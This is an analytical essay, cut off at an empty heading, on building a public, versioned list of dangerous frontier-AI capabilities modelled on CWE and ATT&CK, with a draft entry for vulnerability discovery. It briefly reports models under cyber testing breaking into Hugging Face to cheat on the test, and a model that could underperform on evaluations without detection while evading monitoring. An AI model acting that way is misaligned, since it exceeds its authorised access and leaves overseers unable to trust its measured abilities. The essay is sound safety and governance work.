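# Maintaining a public, versioned list of dangerous AI capabilities

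## What such a list is, and what exists today

In computer security, an enumeration is a public list of flaws or attacks in which every entry has its own identifier, a definition and a record of changes. Its maintainers revise it in numbered releases. The best-known example, the Common Weakness Enumeration, dates from 2006. People rely on it because when a tester in one company and a toolmaker in another both write "CWE-121", they mean the same flaw.

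There appears to be no common public, versioned list of dangerous capabilities for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Dangerous capabilities are things a model can do, or help a person do, that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers all test for them, but the lists that exist differ in what they include and even in what kind of thing an entry is.

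### Capability, propensity, weakness, harm

Lists of AI dangers tend to mix capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do), weaknesses (flaws in a system that someone could exploit) and harms (the damage that follows).

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone asks it to, such as finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's booking software and writing a program that exploits it. A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as sometimes breaking into a server to finish a job it is stuck on, though nobody told it to. A weakness is a flaw in a system, which could be the booking software or the AI product itself, as when a certain wording gets the model past its training to refuse. Harm is the damage that results, such as the hospital losing its bookings and cancelling a week of operations.

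A dangerous capability is distinct from the propensity to use it and from the harm it can cause. If a hospital's own security staff use a model to find a flaw in the booking system, the result is a repair and no harm. A model with a strong propensity to break into servers but no skill at it won't get into any. When the software vendor fixes the booking system, the model's capabilities stay the same. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, separates evidence of potentially dangerous capabilities from evidence of actual harms. A laboratory test can establish that a model is able to write an exploit, but an incident report is needed to establish that an exploit harmed someone.

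An ordinary benchmark tests whether a model can perform a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a dangerous-capability test has to assess how that performance changes a credible path to harm. It describes the path as a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs, AI supplies others, and what matters is how many are still missing. On this view, the same chemistry skill could be dangerous in the hands of one kind of user and nearly irrelevant for another who already had that rung. So an entry for a dangerous capability has to mention a path to harm, but its subject should still be the capability.

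The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* separates capabilities from other sources of risk, and from harms, more clearly than any other official text. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that AI companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. One appendix lists 14 model capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities and the ability to evade human oversight. A separate list has 10 propensities, such as colluding with other AI systems. A third has 13 "affordances" and other sources of risk, roughly the circumstances in which a model operates, such as its access to tools and its number of users. This third list also covers weaknesses, such as how easily someone can remove the model's guardrails. The four systemic risks, listed separately, are the harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks,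 and harmful manipulation.

Even in this text, some of the 14 entries don't identify a dangerous capability. One is the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which names a harm but not what the model would do to cause it. Another is the processing of several kinds of input, such as text, images and audio, which is a capability, but one that a harmless photo-captioning program also has.

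### The security lists

Computer security deals with this problem by keeping several lists, each mostly limited to one kind of thing, rather than one master list.

MITRE, an American not-for-profit organisation that does research for the US government, runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of flaw. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". In CWE-121, the stack-based buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than will fit. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular version of a particular product, and a separate catalogue, CVE, numbers those. CWE is for software developers, hardware designers and security architects, who want to remove such mistakes before a product ships.

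CWE is a hierarchy, with broad "pillars" at the top and "classes", "bases" and "variants" below them in order of increasing detail. *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a guide for practitioners, recommends filing a vulnerability at the base or variant level wherever possible, because a label from the top of the hierarchy gives little help to someone trying to fix the code. According to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026), the release of 28 October 2026 has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses. The rest include groupings and "views", which arrange weaknesses for particular readers, such as Python programmers.

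ATT&CK, also from MITRE, lists what attackers do. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it began in 2013 as a record of how advanced persistent threats (skilled groups that stay inside a victim's network for a long time) operated against corporate Windows networks. MITRE needed the record for a research project on detecting intruders already inside a network. ATT&CK is laid out as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's aim at some stage, and the cells beneath it are techniques for achieving that aim.

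*MITRE ATT&CK*, from the glossary of the training firm CyberDefenders, gives an example of each level. The tactic is Credential Access, meaning the attacker wants passwords. One technique for this is OS Credential Dumping (T1003). One of its sub-techniques, T1003.001, is reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. The procedure is what a known attacker did, such as running the tool Mimikatz. A defender who sees that procedure in an alert can trace it back to the tactic and consider what else an intruder seeking passwords might try.

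The Enterprise matrix in version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Phones and industrial control systems have separate, smaller matrices. The same release added techniques that involve AI, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. AI usually enters ATT&CK this way, as part of something an attacker did. MITRE (2026) describes the whole knowledge base as "grounded in real-world observations". That is very useful to defenders with limited time, but it would be an awkward rule for a list of AI capabilities, since the most important entries may be ones nobody has used yet.

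The OWASP Top 10 is much shorter and has a different purpose. It ranks the ten most critical security risks for web applications, and OWASP, a volunteer-based foundation, describes it as an awareness document for developers. The 2025 edition ranks Broken Access Control first, a category of mistakes that let a user see or change what belongs to someone else. OWASP (2025) chose eight of the ten categories from test data and the other two from a survey of practitioners, reasoning that test data always lags behind what practitioners are seeing. Each category contains several CWE entries, and the full list covers 248.

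OWASP's identifiers are ranks with a year attached. A06 meant "Vulnerable and Outdated Components" in 2021 and means "Insecure Design" in 2025, so "A06" is ambiguous without the year. CWE numbers are not ranks, so a weakness keeps its number even if it becomes more or less common.

OWASP publishes a second ranking for applications built on language models, the kind of AI that produces text. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. These are mostly weaknesses in products, and an application could have all of them even if its model were not capable enough to help anyone make a weapon.

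Shared identifiers let organisations combine their findings. For the 2025 Top 10, a dozen named organisations and several anonymous ones gave OWASP data on more than 2.8 million applications. Many of them are competitors and they use different tools, but they could all report which CWE entries they had found. OWASP could therefore combine the reports and calculate that, on average, 3.73% of tested applications had at least one of the 40 weaknesses under Broken Access Control. Nobody can do the same calculation for frontier AI, because the existing tests have no shared set of labels.

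### The lists that touch frontier AI

The nearest thing to a list of dangerous capabilities is in developer frameworks, in which companies publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if those capabilities appear. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Nine of them describe capability thresholds, which are levels of a capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

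Beyond that, the frameworks agree less. In METR's comparison, Anthropic's framework has "Autonomous AI Research and Development", OpenAI's has "AI Self-improvement", Google DeepMind's has "Machine Learning R&D", and Microsoft's includes AI research under "Advanced Autonomy". These could be four names for the same capability or for four overlapping ones. METR usefully sets the labels side by side, but its table is not a crosswalk, which would show which entry in one list corresponds to which in another.

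Thresholds that share a label can also differ. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns help for novices in creating known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold includes radiological and nuclear weapons and the act of deployment, while OpenAI's has a fixed baseline year, so a model could cross one and not the other.

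Some of the frameworks also mix the four kinds of thing. Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which are harms. xAI's has "Loss of Control", which is an outcome that several different capabilities could lead to. And since each company writes its own list, each can leave things out. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but judged the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. That is a defensible judgment. It is also one that no outsider had a vote on. (The companies have revised these documents repeatedly, which is a subject of its own.)

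The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports an emerging consensus among developers on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The Forum is an industry body whose members at that time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The document has a sensible test for what belongs in a framework. The model must add to the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm must be severe and large in scale, the path to it must be credible, and the damage must be potentially rapid or irreversible. But the three domains are too broad to be entries in a list. "Advanced autonomous behaviour" covers both a model that pursues aims nobody gave it, which is a propensity, and a model that could automate AI research, which is a capability. A test result filed under that heading would not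 show which of the two the testers had found.

MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), by contrast, has the right form but covers a different subject. It extends the design of ATT&CK to attacks on AI, such as poisoning a model's training data or stealing the model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, has 16 tactics. Every technique has an identifier, a creation date, a date of last change and, where one exists, a pointer to the matching ATT&CK entry. Each also has a maturity label: Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. These labels let ATLAS include techniques at different stages of proof, which a list of AI capabilities would also need to do. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques in the matrix as of May 2026, or about 170 with sub-techniques.

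MITRE also avoids renumbering existing entries. When it added the tactic Lateral Movement in October 2025, it used the next free number, AML.TA0015. Outsiders can propose techniques and case studies, and releases are now monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). These practices are close to what a list of dangerous capabilities would need. But ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems, so the ability to design a nerve agent for anyone who asked would not by itself get a model an entry.

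The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks taken from other people's lists. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 sources, according to *The AI risk repository* (2026). Most of its categories describe harms or failures, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and environmental damage. One of its 24 subdomains, 7.2, covers dangerous capabilities. The description of that subdomain in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* groups together eight capabilities that could be separate entries: deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation.

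According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the MIT team runs the repository and reviews suggestions from a public form. It also publishes numbered versions, but the subdomain numbers are not safe to cite. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, while the project's website has the two the other way round. The swap is harmless to a reader browsing the page, but it would make it unclear which risks a regulation citing "4.2" covered.

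The EU code is similarly fragile because it identifies each capability only by its position in a numbered list, so adding an item near the top would change the number of every item below it. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and the Commission publishes the code.

| List | What it lists | Who controls it | Stable identifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer frameworks | Capabilities, with some harms and outcomes | Each company, for its own list | Local labels at best, such as CBRN-3 |
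| Frontier Model Forum taxonomy | Three broad domains of threat | Industry body | None |
| ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | MITRE, with outside submissions | Yes, such as AML.TA0015 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Mostly harms and failures; capabilities in one subdomain | MIT team, with public suggestions | No; two subdomain numbers have changed places |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities, propensities, affordances and harms, separately | European Commission | No; position in the list only |

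Several smaller projects cover related subjects. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* classifies vulnerabilities in AI systems. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* lists hazardous content, such as text that encourages suicide or helps with indiscriminate weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* classifies tests rather than the capabilities they measure.

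As of December 2026, no public, community-run list of the dangerous capabilities of frontier models appears to exist, though a small project could easily have escaped notice. People who would have used such a list have had to do without one. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing language models, reviews earlier measurements of dangerous capabilities and finds them specific to one vendor, confined to a single capability, or impossible to combine into one profile. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models would use dangerous capabilities, first needed a list of them. It took the cyber capabilities from ATT&CK, treating techniques such as Impair Defenses (switching off a victim's security tools) as things a model might be able to do. It took eight chemical weapons capabilities from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and defined seven of its own for misaligned behaviour,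 including survival.

That patchwork counts somewhat in favour of a shared list. It shows that a description of a technique used by human intruders can, with little change, define a model's capability, so the cyber part of the list would not have to start from nothing. For misaligned behaviour, however, the researchers had no equivalent of ATT&CK to borrow from.

### One number instead of a list

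The main alternative to a list is a scalar summary, a single number that describes a model's overall capability. This may be an index score that averages many benchmarks, the amount of computation used in training, or a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. A list instead leads to a capability profile, with a separate result for each dangerous capability.

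A single number is short, ranks every model, and does not require agreement on a list of entries. The AI Act uses such a number when it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. But an overseer cannot tell from this number which capabilities to check. Two models with the same training compute could differ completely in their knowledge of pathogens if only one developer had filtered biology out of the training data.

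A fixed number can also stop serving its purpose. The chairs appointed by the European Commission to lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would reach about 5 to 15 companies, those at the frontier. In a statement published alongside the chapter, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to explore others, including ones based on capabilities, which would require someone to decide which capabilities count.

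## Deciding what counts as an entry

Before choosing which capabilities belong on a list, its maintainers have to decide how broad each entry should be. "Offensive cyber capability" could be one entry, twenty, or several hundred. A single entry would group a model that writes convincing phishing emails with one that can break into a power company. With several hundred, two people testing the same model would probably file the same result under different entries. MITRE has worked on the equivalent problem in CWE for twenty years, and it keeps entries at several levels of breadth and labels each with its level.

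### Pillars, classes, bases and variants

CWE's four levels differ in how much an entry specifies. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* measures this by the number of "dimensions" an entry describes, such as the behaviour that goes wrong, the resource involved, a property of that resource, and the technology or programming language.

A pillar is the most abstract type of weakness. Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682), for example, names only a kind of mistake. A class typically has one or two dimensions. In Uncontrolled Resource Consumption (CWE-400), the behaviour is consumption, but the resource could be anything a program can use up, such as memory or disk space. A base typically has two or three dimensions. In Use of Externally-Controlled Format String (CWE-134), a program uses (behaviour) a template for printing text (resource) that an outsider can alter (property). That is enough detail for a programmer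 to work out how to detect and prevent the flaw. A variant has three to five dimensions and usually belongs to a particular language or technology. For example, CWE-467, the use of sizeof() on a pointer type, can occur only in languages that have pointers.

CWE also has groupings, which collect entries with something in common but are not weaknesses themselves. MITRE called them "categories" until October 2026, when it changed the word because people kept confusing categories with classes (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). Nobody may file a real vulnerability under a grouping, and MITRE's page for one of them, *SFP Secondary Cluster*, labels this use "PROHIBITED". A list of AI capabilities would need the same prohibition, because much of what developers publish today, such as "advanced autonomous behaviour", is a grouping that people use as if it were an entry.

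MITRE's glossary uses the term "loose composite" for something the public thinks of as one weakness but which is a list of separate ones. Its example is "insecure temporary file", where the problem might be the file's permissions or a race between two programs to use it. "Model autonomy" was arguably a loose composite too, and OpenAI has since split it into three.

Version 5.0 of CWE added two relevant elements. "Dimensions" records, as data, which aspects of a weakness an entry is about. MITRE can also attach dimensions to the link between two entries, for example to record that a child involves a more specific kind of resource than its parent. "Overlaps" marks two entries that share part of their scope, which MITRE describes as uncommon but which would be very common for AI capabilities.

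Entries of different sizes can also serve different readers. MITRE's *CWE Cross-section* is a selection of weaknesses at the level of abstraction most likely to suit most audiences. A capability list could likewise offer detailed entries for testers and a shorter selection for lawmakers, as long as both used the same identifiers.

### Why capabilities are harder to cut up

Each entry needs levels because capabilities come in degrees. A model may find flaws in a student's homework but not in a web browser, so a yes-or-no entry would be useless. A buffer overflow is simpler to classify, since a program either writes past the end of its buffer or it doesn't, and according to MITRE's glossary this is always incorrect, whatever the context.

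Capabilities are also dual-use. Many people want a model that can find buffer overflows, even though nobody wants the overflows themselves. CSIS reports that the systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. An attacker could have used the same skill to break in. Unless the entry describes the skill in neutral terms, open-source maintainers who use such a model will appear to be doing something dangerous.

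Capabilities can also combine. According to CSIS, in July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown vulnerability, gave themselves higher privileges, moved from system to system and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. This involved at least three capabilities, along with a propensity to use them. CWE records combinations of weaknesses as either chains or composites. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for the next. In CWE-680, for example, a program miscalculates how much memory it needs, reserves too little, and then overflows it. In a composite, several weaknesses have to be present at once, and removing any one of them removes most of the risk. Both ideas also apply to AI capabilities. An end-to-end cyberattack is a chain of capabilities, and an overseer who can see the links might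 be able to stop the attack by blocking just one.

A model's measured capability also depends on its tools, the time it is given and how much effort testers put into drawing the capability out (elicitation), unlike a stack overflow, which is in the code whether or not anyone looks for it. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better elicitation method. Developers do not all elicit capabilities in the same way, which makes their results hard to compare. The list's maintainers can't fix that, but they can reject any result that comes without a description of the set-up.

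Biology has a good example of why the size of an entry matters. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multi-stage work. Under one entry called "helps novices with virology", these results would seem to contradict each other. With one entry for writing protocols and another for carrying them out, they are two findings about two capabilities. (The laboratory trial is also more than a year old in model terms, so it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.)

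### Admission rules

ATT&CK includes any technique that intruders have used in real attacks, however mundane, so nobody has to argue about whether it is plausible. Under a similar rule, the Hugging Face intrusion would justify an entry, but AI help with a biological weapon would not until somebody had made the weapon.

OpenAI's 2025 framework instead uses a forward-looking rule. To become a "Tracked Category", a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria. OpenAI measures these capabilities whenever it deploys a significant new model and prepares safeguards for them.

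| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Something that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | Skill at chess |
| Measurable | Tests that OpenAI can build or adopt and that closely track the potential for harm | Nuclear weapons work, which nobody can fully study outside a classified setting |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An attack that closes one hospital for a week |
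| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach, at that scale, for that actor or at that cost, with existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI | Running a published exploit against an old server |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody has a feasible way to remedy | Damage that builds slowly and that authorities can still correct |

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. Most ATT&CK techniques would fail, since a typical one is neither new nor nearly severe enough on its own. The two rules therefore produce lists with little in common, even on the same subject.

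The "net new" criterion depends on a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the options. If testers measure a model against current tools, each new model may seem to add little, even as the absolute level of help keeps rising. A baseline fixed to one year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic over time. The Forum leaves the question open. A public list could at least state the baseline in each entry, so that readers don't compare a result measured against 2021 tools with one measured against 2023 tools.

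OpenAI's fifth criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, excludes some large harms. Meta's third cyber threshold, for example, covers widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. That damage could easily be severe, but it probably wouldn't count as instantaneous or irremediable, because the losses accumulate victim by victim and banks can refund some of them. This is odd, since OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one of the sources for its criteria.

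### Does "measurable" exclude a danger because nobody has built the test?

As written, OpenAI's framework lets a capability into its first tier without an existing test, provided OpenAI "can construct or adopt" a suitable one. In practice, the framework comes close to requiring a test, because it has a second tier, "Research Categories", for capabilities that need more research before anyone can rigorously measure them. A capability can also be put there because it does no direct harm but could undermine safeguards. OpenAI studies the capabilities in this tier, but they have no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

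Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is in this second tier. A model that can sandbag makes every other measurement less reliable, so difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to give sandbagging less attention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without detection. OpenAI's framework does call for either finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound for the model's ability, but this is a plan for protecting the other categories.

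People with the right clearances and facilities can study nuclear weapons, so a government laboratory may be able to measure this capability even though OpenAI cannot. A public list that copied the measurability criterion would have to specify who must be able to measure the capability.

A measurable capability can also become hard to measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen the material in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 more recent high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In the gap between the two tests, the capability was harder to measure but no less dangerous, so it would have been absurd to take it off the list.

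Requiring a test for each capability makes sense in a developer framework. If a model crosses a threshold, the company may have to delay its release, so its staff need some way to tell whether the model has crossed it. Without a test, each company could declare that its models were below the threshold, and nobody could prove otherwise. But an entry in a public list need not trigger anything by itself. It can carry the note "no accepted test", which is useful information, especially to anyone deciding what research to fund.

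So a public list would do better to admit capabilities that are plausible and potentially severe, and to record the other three criteria as facts about each entry. Admission would then depend heavily on plausibility, and a lax reading of it would fill the list with far-fetched capabilities. Maintainers could prevent that by requiring a written account of how the capability could lead to harm, with each step specific enough for an expert to dispute. OpenAI may itself change the rule, since its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs an approach that extends beyond the current framework.

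### Two divisions of cyber capability

Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, has published the taxonomy it uses for its own work. Its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* separates a capability, which is a kind of action or goal, from a domain, which is the environment where the model applies it. For example, reconnaissance is a capability, but it involves very different work before an attack, when the intruder has only public information, and after the intruder has a foothold inside the network. Irregular lists five main capabilities and gives four examples of domains, including mobile devices and industrial control systems. Listing capabilities and domains separately takes nine headings, while listing every combination would take twenty.

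The five capabilities are reconnaissance, building malware and tools, using tools, staying hidden, and "infection vectors", or ways of getting in. Each divides into sub-capabilities and then into instances that suggest a test. Irregular aims for completeness only at the top level and offers the lower levels as notable examples.

It leaves out general programming and the ability to plan and coordinate long tasks, even though it describes programming skill as probably correlated with cyber skill and weak planning as a common limitation of AI systems. Its main reason is sensible, since counting programming because attackers need it would mean counting English too. But planning still has to go somewhere on the list, because both intruders and people directing long series of experiments need it. That suggests a separate entry that the cyber and biology entries can point to.

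A separate list of "strengths" covers things that would greatly help an attacker, such as breaking the common encryption methods AES or RSA. It also includes access to the internal documents of a company like Microsoft. That access is an advantage the attacker has rather than a capability of the model, so testing the model would not reveal it.

Version 1.1 of Irregular's taxonomy, from April 2025, added a sub-capability called "Vulnerability Discovery and Identification", which is the ability to recognise known vulnerabilities and judge which ones matter. Finding new flaws is "Vulnerability Research", and writing code to use them is "Vulnerability Exploitation". The distinction is good, but the name is misleading because most people would look for new flaws under "discovery". Stable identifiers would reduce the confusion, but Irregular's headings have none. The taxonomy's licence forbids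 distributing adapted versions, so a public list could cite it but would need permission to build on its text.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) starts from the outcomes that companies want to prevent. The Forum's member firms have converged on two thresholds: a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, as a major marker.

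These thresholds are useful for deciding when to add safeguards, but they would make poor entries. Each describes a chain of many capabilities, and their key terms have no agreed meaning. The Forum acknowledges that developers use their own judgment about what counts as "significant" help, and that there is little consensus on what makes a target well protected. The frameworks also generally don't address what highly skilled, well-funded attackers might do with a model, although the Forum notes that those attackers may cause the greatest harm.

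Lower down, the Forum lists six skills that developers commonly test, and this list is closer to Irregular's. But it treats "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" as one skill, while Irregular divides it into three. A company reporting under the Forum's scheme and a tester using Irregular's could examine the same model and produce results that nobody could compare.

### A model entry

The draft below shows what an entry for one of these capabilities might contain. The identifiers are made up, and the top level adapts part of OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability.

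| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | DC-0017 |
| Name | Automated discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Definition | The ability of an AI model to find security flaws unknown to a program's maintainers, alone or by helping a person who could not otherwise find them |
| Path to harm | An attacker uses the flaws to enter important systems before the maintainers can repair them |
| Scope limits | Covers source code and compiled programs. Leaves out writing exploits (DC-0018), recognising known flaws (DC-0019), general programming, and any tendency to look for flaws without instructions |
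| Level 1 | Speeds up a trained person's search in ordinary software |
| Level 2 | Finds serious flaws in widely used software while a person directs the search |
| Level 3 | Finds flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems without a person guiding each step |
| Accepted evidence | Tests on flaws that became public after the model's training; expert assessments in which maintainers confirm new flaws; trials comparing people with and without the model; incident reports. Levels 2 and 3 need at least two kinds |
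| Set-up to report | Tools, time, computing budget, safeguards on or off, and the tester's name |
| Related entries | Can lead to DC-0018; overlaps with DC-0019; forms part of the chain DC-0040, end-to-end cyberattack |
| Status | Active; seen in an incident; accepted tests exist |
| Examples | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026; Astra, September 2026 |
| History | Version 0.1, December 2026: first draft |

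This is roughly a base-level entry. It specifies a task and a kind of target but no language or technology, so "finds memory errors in C programs" would be a variant of it.

The most debatable choice is to separate finding a flaw from exploiting it, since Astra did both and testers often examine the two together. The two are separate because defenders need discovery much more than they need working exploits, and an overseer might well want to be more lenient with a model that can only find flaws. The split also makes people read the evidence more carefully. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench belongs under DC-0018 because that test covers exploiting known flaws. The evidence for DC-0017 is that Astra found two zero-days during the follow-up test and, in expert-led assessments, unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. One route to OpenAI's Critical level requires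 a model both to find zero-days and to develop working exploits for them, which corresponds to Level 3 of DC-0017 together with the top level of DC-0018.

The overlap with DC-0019 exists because a model that reports an already published flaw may only be repeating the publication from its training data. The accepted tests therefore use flaws that became public after the model was trained.

"Hardened" would need its own definition because there is no consensus on what it means. Meta's framework gives fully patched software and multi-factor authentication as examples of good protection for a corporate network, and a tester can at least check for both.

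Results also need more than two values. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had. Neither "yes" nor "no" would have been accurate for those 25 days, so the list should let testers report "cannot rule out". It should also use "not shown" instead of "absent", because a failed attempt to elicit a capability gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

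The history field is short now, but it will grow. MITRE's *CWE-121*, the page for the stack-based buffer overflow, was submitted in July 2006 and lists 28 dated modifications, the latest from October 2026. In its *Schema Documentation* (2026), MITRE requires editors to mark any change to an entry's meaning as critical, so that people who depend on the entry notice. On the CWE-121 page, MITRE also includes a note asking users not to force a vulnerability into a detailed entry that doesn't fit. DC-0017 should have a similar note. If a model starts doing something only loosely like finding flaws in software, such as finding them in the design of a chip, testers should propose a new entry.

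### How much to publish

The CWE-121 page prints vulnerable code and explains how an attacker can use the mistake to take over a program. Hardly anyone objects, because many programmers need to know what to avoid and can then fix their code. In biology, by contrast, few people need the details of a test for weapons capability, and nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities as quickly as programmers can fix code.

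Still, much is already public. The Forum's biosafety brief defines its main threshold by the kind of person the model helps, the amount of help and the resources available without the model. It names broad areas to test, such as acquiring materials, designing a weapon and releasing it. OpenAI publishes a similar list of five stages. Neither includes test questions, and an entry written at the same level of detail would give an attacker nothing new.

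CWE's users find entries one level more detailed than its classes most helpful. In biology, an entry that detailed would identify the exact step where novices fail and whether a model gets them past it. Testers want that information, but so would someone planning an attack. A public biology list may therefore have to stop at something like CWE's class level, even where its maintainers know more.

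An entry could have a public part and a restricted annex that only vetted testers would see. The public part would contain the identifier, definition, levels, status, history and overall results. The annex would contain the test questions, passing scores and results for each step. CSIS similarly recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods for auditors but no instructions that would help with misuse. Cyber entries would also need an annex, because public test questions can end up in training data and make the scores much less reliable.

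When tests are secret, outsiders can't check whether two laboratories ran the same test or whether the test was any good. Maintainers could reduce this problem by giving each restricted test a public version number and naming the people who reviewed it. They should also print the reason for each omission. OpenAI reserves the right to redact its published results "to protect intellectual property or safety", and readers can't tell which of those reasons explains a given redaction.

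## Who decides, and who pays

The draft entry DC-0017 separates finding software flaws from writing exploits for them. A developer whose model can do only the first would probably welcome that split, and so might a company that sells tests, because it could sell a separate test for each. The list needs people to settle such questions and money to pay for their time. MITRE's staff decide what goes into ATT&CK. CWE also involves a board and several working groups, and OWASP puts its ranking to a vote.

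### MITRE's two lists

Anyone can propose a technique for ATT&CK, preferably with published reports of intruders using it, and outsiders supply much of the material. Only MITRE's staff decide what is added. They check the reports, judge whether the technique is new, write the text and credit the contributor.

In February 2026 MITRE set up an Advisory Council for ATT&CK, covering strategy, content, quality standards and how to sustain the programme. MITRE (2026) describes the council as independent, though two of its twelve members work for MITRE, one of whom leads ATT&CK. The council "does not have governing authority over ATT&CK", so MITRE's staff decide if they and the council disagree.

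Six of the ten outside members work for companies that sell security products or services: Microsoft, Google, Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, Huntress and Tidal Cyber. Two work for large organisations that mainly need to defend themselves, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. The other two are an academic and an official from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). No other government has a seat, which would be a problem for a capability list meant for regulators in several countries.

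Staff control works for ATT&CK partly because its admission rule leaves little to argue about. The editors of a capability list would have to judge whether a path to harm is plausible before anyone has followed it, and that judgement is much harder to leave to one organisation's employees.

CWE gives outsiders a larger role in drafting. A board deals with the programme's direction, and separate groups work on particular subjects. MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)* describes an AI Working Group, which people from the CWE and CVE communities set up to find and fix gaps in CWE's coverage of AI. Anyone can ask to join by email. People can also argue about definitions or submit new ones on a lightly moderated public mailing list.

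CWE-1427 went through this process. It covers applications that put untrusted text into a language model's prompt without separating it from the instructions, which is the weakness behind prompt injection. An employee of Praetorian, a security company, submitted it in June 2024. The AI Working Group discussed it over several meetings and suggested changes to many parts of the entry. MITRE published it that November, in version 4.16. The entry's history credits the submitter and the group but doesn't show what they disagreed about.

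### How OWASP ranked the risks of language models

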